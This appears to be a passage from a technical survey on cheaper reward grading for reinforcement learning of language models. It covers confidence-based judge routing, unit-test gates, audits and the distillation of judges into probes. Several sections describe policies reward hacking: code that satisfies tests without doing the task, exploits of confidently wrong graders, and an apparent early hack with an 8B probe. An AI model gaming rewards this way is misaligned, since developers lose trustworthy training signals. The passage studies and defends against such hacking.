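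Token confidence falls when the model gives more probability to words that aren't valid verdicts. The model reasons only when both token confidence and the gap between the probabilities of A and B are below their thresholds. For the larger model, the thresholds are 15.1 for token confidence and 0.642 for the gap, the averages on training pairs it judged correctly. With probabilities of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, the gap is 0.5, which is below its threshold. If each of the 20 other tokens has a probability of one in a million, token confidence is 13.8 and the model reasons. If each has a probability of one in ten million, token confidence is 16.1 and the model answers A without reasoning.

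The table shows the results for 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Always fast | Always slow | Hybrid | Tokens saved compared with always slow | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 22.5% | 27.1% |

The hybrid keeps all of the average gain from reasoning, but it saves less compute on harder items. On JudgeBench the model is seldom confident, so it reasons about nine items in ten. Difficulty has the same effect within RM-Bench, where the 4-billion-parameter version gave an immediate verdict on 83% of safety pairs, 7% of mathematics pairs and 1% of coding pairs. The model therefore reasons most often where reasoning helps a judge most, but a developer training a policy on mathematics or code would save very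 little compute.

The reported savings don't quite fit the stated rule. Requiring both measures to be low should trigger reasoning less often than either threshold alone, and so save more tokens. But on RewardBench, using both thresholds saved 39%, while using the preference gap alone saved 58%. These savings better fit a rule that triggers reasoning when either measure is low. A developer who copies the method should test both rules.

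Wu and colleagues see room for a better router, because choosing the right mode for every item would raise accuracy on JudgeBench to 90.3%. But much of that apparent room could come from lucky guesses, which no router can identify in advance. Two judges with accuracies of 65.1% and 72.4% and unrelated errors would both be wrong on 9.6% of items, so a perfect choice between them would also score about 90%.

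A similar model, *CAMEL* (2026), averaged 76.8 on the same benchmarks with fast verdicts, 82.9 when it always reflected, and 81.1 when it reflected only on low-confidence verdicts. Reflecting selectively kept about 70% of the gain. In both models, the result depends on where the developer sets the confidence threshold and how informative the confidence is.

### Routing when the policy drifts

A developer sets a router's threshold using one set of answers. Training changes the policy, so by step 500 the answers may be longer, more polished or wrong in new ways. If more of them are unfamiliar, a fixed threshold sends more pairs to the judge and costs rise. Xu and colleagues compared 1,536 pairs per batch and sent 92 to 276 of them to a service that accepted 200 requests per minute. They suggest adjusting the threshold to stay within such a limit. This keeps the cost steady, but a smaller share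 of the unfamiliar pairs reaches the judge as their number grows.

RACER, the router that Zhang and colleagues built to switch a judge's thinking mode on and off, prepares for such changes in advance. It reads an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and both answers, and chooses a mode before the judge runs. It learns from items on which the team recorded both modes' verdicts and token costs. Its objective is:

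maximise the lowest accuracy over all distributions within distance δ of the training data

subject to: the highest average cost over those distributions ≤ C

The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. RACER approximates the worst case by giving training items new weights:

weight for accuracy ∝ exp((average accuracy − item's accuracy) / τ)

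weight for cost ∝ exp((item's cost − average cost) / τ)

Suppose the router's choices lead to correct verdicts on three of four items. With τ = 1, the misjudged item gets 48% of the weight instead of 25%, and a smaller τ gives it even more. The router then has to perform well on a mixture with many more items like that one. During training, the algorithm also adjusts a penalty on compute, and the router favours reasoning where the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for the extra tokens.

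The team tested the two kinds of protection separately, with a budget of twice the cost of a non-reasoning judgment. In the test where reasoning was relatively cheaper on the new items than on the training items, every router stayed within budget, and protecting accuracy gave the best results. In the test where reasoning was relatively more expensive on the new items, the version that protected only cost consistently stayed within budget, but it was less accurate than both the version that protected accuracy and the router with no protection. A developer therefore has to decide whether going over budget or losing accuracy is worse.

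With an inference budget four times what non-reasoning judging uses, RACER with the 8-billion-parameter judge reached 90.0% accuracy over three benchmarks it hadn't trained on. The best of three other routers reached 88.9%. RACER used 3.9 times the non-reasoning amount per item and that router used 3.4 times, so some of RACER's lead may come from using more of the budget.

RACER's worst case only reweights items already in the training data. This limit matters in reinforcement learning because the method can prepare the router for more hard mathematics questions, but not for a kind of answer absent from the data. Zhang and colleagues also warn that too large a distance makes the router overly cautious, so it uses too little reasoning. They tested RACER on fixed datasets rather than on a policy in training.

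The router can also be updated during training. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) presents BayesianRouter, which chooses among several reward models for each pair of answers and revises its estimates of each model's reliability as the policy trains. The experiments use online DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, and don't cover methods such as GRPO.

### Letting a free check decide

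Some tasks come with a check that costs almost nothing compared with a judge, such as unit tests for code. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using one as a gate while training Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, on software engineering:

1. The system applies the policy's code changes in a separate environment, so the policy can't tamper with the machine that runs the tests.
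2. The tests run. A submission that fails doesn't go to the judge.
3. If it passes, a judge examines the submitted code and the tests for signs of reward hacking, such as code that satisfies the tests without doing the task.
4. If the judge classes the submission as a successful hack, its reward becomes zero.

Running the judge only on submissions that pass makes sense because a failed submission has no reward for the judge to take away. If 30% of 1,024 rollouts pass, the judge runs on 307 of them. That number grows as the policy improves, reaching 717 at a pass rate of 70%. Skipping the failures still matters at Beam's scale, since its reinforcement learning produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks across all kinds of tasks.

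The gate doesn't help when a correct solution fails because of a bad test. Reflection AI handles this separately, with judges that investigate groups of rollouts in which every attempt failed. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026) describes TinyV, which uses a small language model during training to recover correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected.

### When the cheap grader is confidently wrong

The main objection to routing by confidence is that the judge never checks the grader's confident errors, which are the ones a policy is most likely to exploit. Suppose the low-compute grader gives high scores, with high confidence, to answers in an assertive tone. Training then makes that tone more common, and none of those rollouts reach the judge. The share of rollouts sent to the judge may even fall, which looks like an improvement in efficiency.

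Xu and colleagues' router has a partial defence, because its uncertainty score, u, measures distance from the grader's training data and should rise if the policy drifts to text unlike that data. In their tests, u was higher on both benchmarks than on data like the training set. The defence is weaker when a bad answer resembles the good ones in the training data. RM-Bench's hard pairs are a similar case, because the better answer is the plainer one. When the router sent 44% of pairs to R1, it achieved 94% of R1's possible gain on the easy pairs but only 60% on the hard ones.

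Wu and colleagues counted confident errors directly. On 1,523 of 14,632 benchmark items, the 8-billion-parameter model's fast verdict was wrong and its reasoned verdict was right. The router escalated 1,459 of these (95.8%) and missed 64. This is a good result, but the router had to escalate 61% of all items to achieve it. The answers were also fixed, and nobody had optimised them against the model. Training rewards a policy for producing more cases like the missed 64, so the 95.8% rate may soon fall.

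Making better use of the weaker grader's own rewards can't fully solve this problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows why with a small simulation of two groups of answers. One group is correct and the other is a hack, but the training data fits equally well whichever group is the hack. An update that removes the hack in one case removes correct answers in the other. Finding out which group is correct requires outside information, such as a stronger judge's verdicts on some of the accepted answers.

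The developer then has to choose which of the grader's confident judgments to check. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), errors on answers that get a low reward, or that the policy almost never produces, have little effect on training. Giving bad answers a high reward does the most harm. This suggests checking the confident judgments that give a high reward, as Beam's gate does.

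*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests this idea in GRPO with a weak check and a limited number of audits by a strong verifier. The audits go to rollouts that passed the weak check, starting with the groups that have the fewest passes, because an undetected hack gets the largest advantage there. The audit budget is a fraction of the number of passes, so the number of audits falls as hacking declines.

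A hack that an audit catches gets a reward of 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for failing. If a is 1 and b is 0, this is −1. The penalty matters because the audits miss some hacks. If they catch 60% and reduce those rewards to 0, a hack still earns 0.4 on average, which is better than failing. With the penalty, it earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training discourages hacking.

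This recipe suppressed hacking in both of the paper's test environments, which is the most direct support for the reply to the objection. But the policies had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the runs covered 40 steps after hacking had appeared, so they don't show whether hacking would return later. The audits also missed a gradual change in answer length.

Another approach uses a trained detector instead of the grader's confidence. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one model searches for exploits, which are answers that a frozen reward model wrongly scores highly, and an auditor learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activations. During the real training run, the auditor reduces the reward for answers that look like exploits. It can do this even when the reward model is confidently wrong, but it was trained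 only on exploits that the first model found.

Random checks are easy to add to any of these methods. If an exploit makes up 5% of the rollouts that the router would accept, checking 60 of those rollouts at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one example of it. A developer can also track how often the judge disagrees with confident verdicts, and escalate more rollouts when that rate rises. All of this assumes that the judge can recognise the exploit. The gold judge in the earlier experiments with reasoning judges gave high scores to deceptive answers, so sending it more of them wouldn't have helped.

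## Distilling a judge into a cheap scalar head

A developer can run the judge on a fixed set of answers before reinforcement learning and train a scalar head to predict its scores, whereas routing keeps the judge running throughout training. The head then scores every rollout without generating text, so it uses little compute. It can keep most of the judge's accuracy on answers like the labelled ones, but may be less accurate if the policy learns to write different kinds of answers.

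### Training the head

Distilling a judge takes three steps:

1. The judge scores a set of answers of varied quality. It can reason at length or vote, because it does this only once.
2. The developer trains a model to predict those scores from the prompt and answer alone, without the critique.
3. During reinforcement learning, the trained model supplies the reward.

The developer can train the whole model or freeze it and train only a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If the judge's labels are yes or no, the head outputs the probability of a yes:

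p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers inside the model at the last token of its input. Training a probe adjusts only w and b. The loss is usually binary cross-entropy, as for DeepSeek's filter, which is −log p when the label is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no.

A hard label like this records only the verdict. A soft label records the probability q(s) that the judge gave to each possible score s, and the head learns to match it with its own probabilities p(s):

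loss = sum over s of q(s) × log(q(s) / p(s))

Suppose the judge gives one answer probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for scores of 3, 4 and 5, and gives another answer 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Both have a hard label of 4, but their expected scores are 4.2 and 3.8. If the head predicts the second distribution for the first answer, the hard-label loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51, the same as for the correct distribution. The soft-label loss is 0.22 instead of 0, so training on soft labels corrects the mistake.

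Training on soft labels also gives the head some of the benefit of voting. The head's input doesn't include the critique, so its best prediction is the average label over all the critiques the judge might have written. Voting estimates the same average by sampling critiques.

### When the labels pay for themselves

Distillation saves computation once the run is long enough to repay the cost of the labels:

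break-even rollouts = (labelling cost + training cost) / (judge's cost per rollout − head's cost per rollout)

In the earlier example with models of 8 billion parameters, a scalar score takes 24 trillion operations, a reasoned judgment takes 40 trillion, and 32 votes take 536 trillion. Training the whole scalar model once on an answer takes 72 trillion, so labeling an answer with 32 votes and then training on it takes 608 trillion. For 20,000 answers, the total is about 12 quintillion operations.

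| What the head replaces | Saving per rollout | Break-even rollouts | Training steps of 1,024 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reasoned judgment | 16 trillion | 760,000 | 742 |
| 32 votes | 512 trillion | 23,750 | 23 |

Over 800 steps, replacing a single judgment with the head saves almost no computation. Using one judgment per label instead of 32 votes would lower that break-even point to 137 steps. The time saving comes sooner, because labelling happens before training and doesn't delay the optimiser. Later runs on similar prompts can reuse the head without new labels.

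### A probe trained for $2.43

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distilled GPT-4o's verdicts into a probe. They used science questions, each with a list of weighted criteria. A frozen Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and the probe returns the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The reward is the weighted average of these probabilities. For example, weights of 5, 3 and 2 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 give a reward of (4.5 + 0.6 + 1.6)/10 = 0.67.

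The team tested the graders on fixed answers by comparing three ways of getting a verdict from the same model. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on met and unmet criteria and equals 1 when every verdict matches GPT-4o's.

| Model size | Written verdict | Probability of "Yes" against "No" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

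The small model's activations evidently contain information that isn't reflected in its written verdicts. Those verdicts wrongly accepted a criterion in 33.7% of all decisions, compared with 6.7% for the probe. For example, one criterion required an answer about stars to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The answer said only that hydrogen becomes helium, but the model's written verdict marked the criterion as met. Some of the gap comes from training, since fine-tuning the small model on GPT-4o's verdicts raised its written score from 0.443 to 0.708.

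For reinforcement learning, the team trained a probe on 500 answers with 3,766 criterion labels, which cost about $2.43, and then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 800 steps of 32 rollouts each. At the same price per answer, grading all 25,600 rollouts with GPT-4o would have cost about $124, so the savings covered the cost of the labels after roughly 500 rollouts, or 16 steps. Compared with running an 8-billion-parameter judge locally, the probe saved about 3 seconds of judging time per rollout. If each second saved is worth one GPU-second at $2 an hour, the savings cover the cost of the labels after about 1,460 rollouts, or 46 steps.

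GPT-4o scored the final policies on 100 questions that the team had held back:

| Reward | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Policy's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
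| 8B judge, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The intervals for the 1.7B probe and the 8B judge overlap, and they don't include the variation between training runs, so it is safer to conclude that the probe did about as well as the judge than that it did better. Judging took 2.33 hours with the probe and 24.98 hours with the judge, a ratio of 10.7. The whole run was only 1.26 times faster with the probe, because the judge's calls ran in parallel and the policy's own work took just as long.

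The 8B judge was also a weak baseline. It hadn't been trained to judge, while the probe had been trained on GPT-4o's labels. The judge was also prompted to output a 0 or 1 with no explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how the probe compares with a judge that reasons at length, which would take much longer but might train a better policy. No policy was trained directly on GPT-4o's verdicts, so we can't tell how much was lost in distillation.

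### Distilling a judge that reasons

In that study, GPT-4o wrote only a short justification for each criterion. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai et al., 2026) distilled a judge that reasons before it scores. The judge grades images made from text prompts from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities, including realism and how well the image matches the prompt.

The teacher has 27 billion parameters and was trained on human scores. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a probability for each score. The student has 9 billion parameters, takes only the prompt and image as input, and is trained with the soft-label loss to match the teacher's probabilities. The evaluation measured how often each grader agreed with people about which of two images was better.

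| Grader | Tokens written | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 27B reasoning teacher | Full reasoning | 89.6% |
| 9B student, distilled from the teacher's scores | 1 | 88.6% |
| 9B reasoning judge, trained like the teacher | About 750 | 84.0% |
| 9B student, trained to reason like the teacher | About 750 | 83.1% |
| 9B direct scorer, trained on human scores | 1 | 74.6% |

The student scored only one point below its teacher and 14 points above the direct scorer. The student and the direct scorer both write a single token, so the teacher's probabilities were much better training data than the human scores. Each training image usually had only one human score, and you can't tell from one score how close the decision was. The teacher can also label images that nobody has scored.

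Jin and colleagues then used the student to train an image generator. The student's score changes smoothly with the image, so the optimiser can calculate directly how to change the generator to raise the score. On 400 prompts, professional annotators preferred the trained generator's image more often than the original's, by 41.3 percentage points. The team didn't train a generator with the teacher's scores for comparison, so the result shows that the distilled reward is useful but not how much distillation reduced image quality. Language models produce separate tokens, so they can't use the direct calculation as easily and would normally still need a method such as GRPO.

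### Compressing the reasoning instead of removing it

*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the judge's reasoning without removing it. Its judge, LatentGRM, compares two answers using a list of criteria. A comparable judge writes about 580 to 720 tokens per judgment, while LatentGRM produces 64 to 79 vectors, lists of numbers that the model feeds back into itself. Each vector blends the model's internal representations of ten likely tokens, so one step can carry more information than one word.

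Training has two stages:

1. An encoder divides written evaluations into chunks of about eight tokens, mostly at the ends of sentences and clauses, and compresses each chunk into a vector. A decoder learns to continue the evaluation from these vectors, so the vectors have to preserve its content.
2. The judge learns to produce the vectors itself from the prompt and answers, and then to name the better answer. Random noise makes repeated judgments differ, so the judge can still vote.

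With 8 billion parameters and five votes, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% on eight benchmarks. A judge trained on the same 35,612 examples, but which wrote out its evaluations, averaged 68.1%. On the four timed benchmarks, LatentGRM was 6.1 to 7.0 times faster. It was faster because it took fewer steps, since each step took about as long as writing a token.

LatentGRM is still slower than a scalar head, which takes no sequential steps, and its pairwise verdicts must be converted before GRPO can use them. Yuan and colleagues tested it only on fixed answers, so its effect on a policy is unknown.

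Some distillation methods don't aim for cheaper judgments. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, combine three specialist judges, for mathematics, code and safety, into one student of the same size. The student writes a critique, and the relevant specialist supplies a training signal for every token:

signal = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.1, the signal is +1.61 and training makes the token more likely. The student averaged 79.5% on 12 test sets, compared with 79.1% for the specialists. A developer can therefore run one judge instead of three, but each judgment still takes a lot of compute because the student's critiques are long. They averaged 3,488 tokens, or 4,395 when the specialists also saw a list of evaluation criteria during training.

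### How far data can replace reasoning

A scalar model trained on enough labels can perform almost as well as a reasoning judge of the same size. The table compares the verdicts Wu and colleagues' model gives immediately and after reasoning with those of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model also built on Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Training examples | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
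| Immediate verdict | 20,000 | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Reasoned verdict | 20,000 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 20 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on a thousand times as many examples, closed most of the gap between judging immediately and judging after reasoning. The examples also differ in quality and the models in training method, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the number of examples. The reasoning judge is still clearly better on the subtle errors in RM-Bench.

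Collecting 20 million labels for a single run wouldn't make sense. A run of 800 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step needs 819,200 grades, so 20 million labels is more than 24 such runs would need. Collecting that many can make sense for a public model like this one, because many developers can use it without collecting their own labels.

### Checks that need intermediate steps

A scalar head computes its score in one pass through the model, so it can't work through a long calculation. Distillation can teach it which answers the judge tends to reject, but not how to solve a new problem that takes many steps. In the RRM experiments, a 7-billion-parameter judge lost 10.5 points on mathematics and code when it had to answer directly.

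Yuan and colleagues also trained a judge to pick the better answer immediately. With five votes, it averaged 71.8% on four test sets, compared with 72.1% for the written judge and 73.5% for LatentGRM. On RewardBench's harder chat items, it scored 67.4%, compared with 70.5% for the written judge and 73.0% for LatentGRM. It trailed both judges slightly on average and by more on these harder items. But RRM's reasoning lowered accuracy on them, so the result probably depends on how the judges were trained.

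A detailed rubric can reduce how much a grader has to reason out. One of Xie and colleagues' questions asks for the average time between collisions in a gas, and one criterion is that the solution should convert the most probable speed to the average speed by multiplying by 2/√π. One answer skipped this step but looked clear and consistent. With the criterion, a grader only has to check for the conversion, rather than work out that it was necessary. This may be why a small probe did so well on science questions, and it suggests that the result won't carry over to prompts with vague criteria or none.

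### Losing the critique

A written critique is also useful as feedback. Yuan and colleagues had a model revise 240 answers with and without critiques, and 56.7% of the revised answers met every criterion with a critique, compared with 34.2% without one. A developer investigating a suspicious reward can also read a critique to find out what the judge overlooked, which a single score doesn't show. Xie and colleagues' probe gives less detail than a critique but more than a single score, because it outputs a separate probability for each criterion.

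A separate model can turn compressed reasoning back into text. One such model reconstructed evaluations from LatentGRM's vectors, and 57.5% of the answers revised with these reconstructions met every criterion. The developer could run this model only on the few rollouts they want to inspect. A fluent reconstruction can still change one of the judge's assessments, so it is less reliable evidence than a critique the judge wrote itself.

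### When the policy leaves the labelled data

A head trained on a judge's scores for one set of answers can be less accurate on others. On answers like its training data, Xie and colleagues' 1.7B probe agreed with GPT-4o on 84.3% of criteria. When they added an equal number of answers from two other model families, Mistral and OLMo, agreement over the combined set fell to 74.6%, which implies about 65% on the new answers alone. By the same calculation, agreement for the 1.7B model's written verdicts fell from 59% to about 46%. The new answers were harder for both methods, but the probe's agreement fell more, by about 19 percentage points compared with 13.

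Changing the subject area of the questions had a smaller effect. A probe trained on science questions scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical labels.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test than either of these, because the policy moves towards whatever the head overrates. A developer can respond by having the judge score a sample of recent rollouts during training, adding the new labels to the old ones, and retraining the head. Keeping the old labels helps the head stay accurate on ordinary answers. As with audits, the sample should favour high-reward rollouts and include some random ones. A developer who also uses routing will already have the judge's verdicts on the escalated rollouts.

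Relabelling is cheap when the trained part is small. In Xie and colleagues' set-up, labelling 500 answers at the start and again every 100 steps would take eight sets of labels and cost about $19 in total, compared with $124 for having GPT-4o grade everything. With GRPO, changing the head between steps doesn't cause old and new scores to conflict, as long as the same version scores every rollout in a group.

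To decide when to relabel, a developer can periodically have the judge grade 50 recent answers. At about 7.5 criteria each, this gives 375 labels for roughly 24 cents. The margin of error would be about 4 points if the labels were independent. Labels on the same answer are correlated, so the real margin is wider, but the check should still detect a fall from 84% to 65%.

Relabelling can't help once the policy produces outputs that both the head and the judge score too highly, because a head trained on the new labels will repeat the judge's errors.

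### Why didn't the probe lead to reward hacking?

In the Meta and Yale experiments, judges trained to predict a stronger model's scores without reasoning all led to reward hacking. The 1.7B probe is a smaller grader of the same general kind, but the policy trained with it seems to have improved. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, a member of Xie and colleagues' team preferred the trained policy's answer 72 times and the original model's 6 times. Several differences between the studies could explain why the results differ.

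Xie and colleagues measured their policies at step 800, with 32 rollouts per step, while the Meta and Yale runs lasted up to 1,200 steps. Policies in those longer runs often improved before their gold scores fell, so the policy trained with the probe may not have reached the decline. Xie and colleagues also used trial runs to choose a stable set-up, including the checkpoint and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Less stable settings might have led to more hacking.

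The rubrics are another possible explanation. Training against a 14-billion-parameter judge led to hacking in the Meta and Yale experiments even when the judge had criteria for each prompt, so criteria alone don't prevent it. But that judge gave one overall score, while the probe checks each criterion separately. Many of the science criteria also name a specific fact or formula, which is harder to fake than general helpfulness.

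The choice of evaluator explains less. Each study used one model both to label the training data and to score the final policies, so either study could miss hacks that fool its model. GPT-4o may have missed some that gpt-oss-120b would have caught. The human evaluation makes it unlikely that the whole gain was false, but it compared the policy only with an untrained starting point.

The larger probes suggest that the two studies disagree less than they seem. The 8B probe was the most accurate of the four on fixed answers but trained the worst policy. It gave an average reward of 1.000 in a sample of 32 rollouts at step 800, while GPT-4o gave that policy 0.506 on the held-out questions. One of the policy's answers repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o scored it zero. This looks like early reward hacking, or at least like a grader that no longer separates the policy's better answers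 from its worse ones. The 1.7B probe showed a smaller gap, with an average reward of 0.911 and a GPT-4o score of 0.643. The rewards and GPT-4o scores come from different questions, so the gaps are only rough.

Continuing the 1.7B run well past step 800 would help settle the question, especially if people and a model other than GPT-4o scored the policy's answers every hundred steps.
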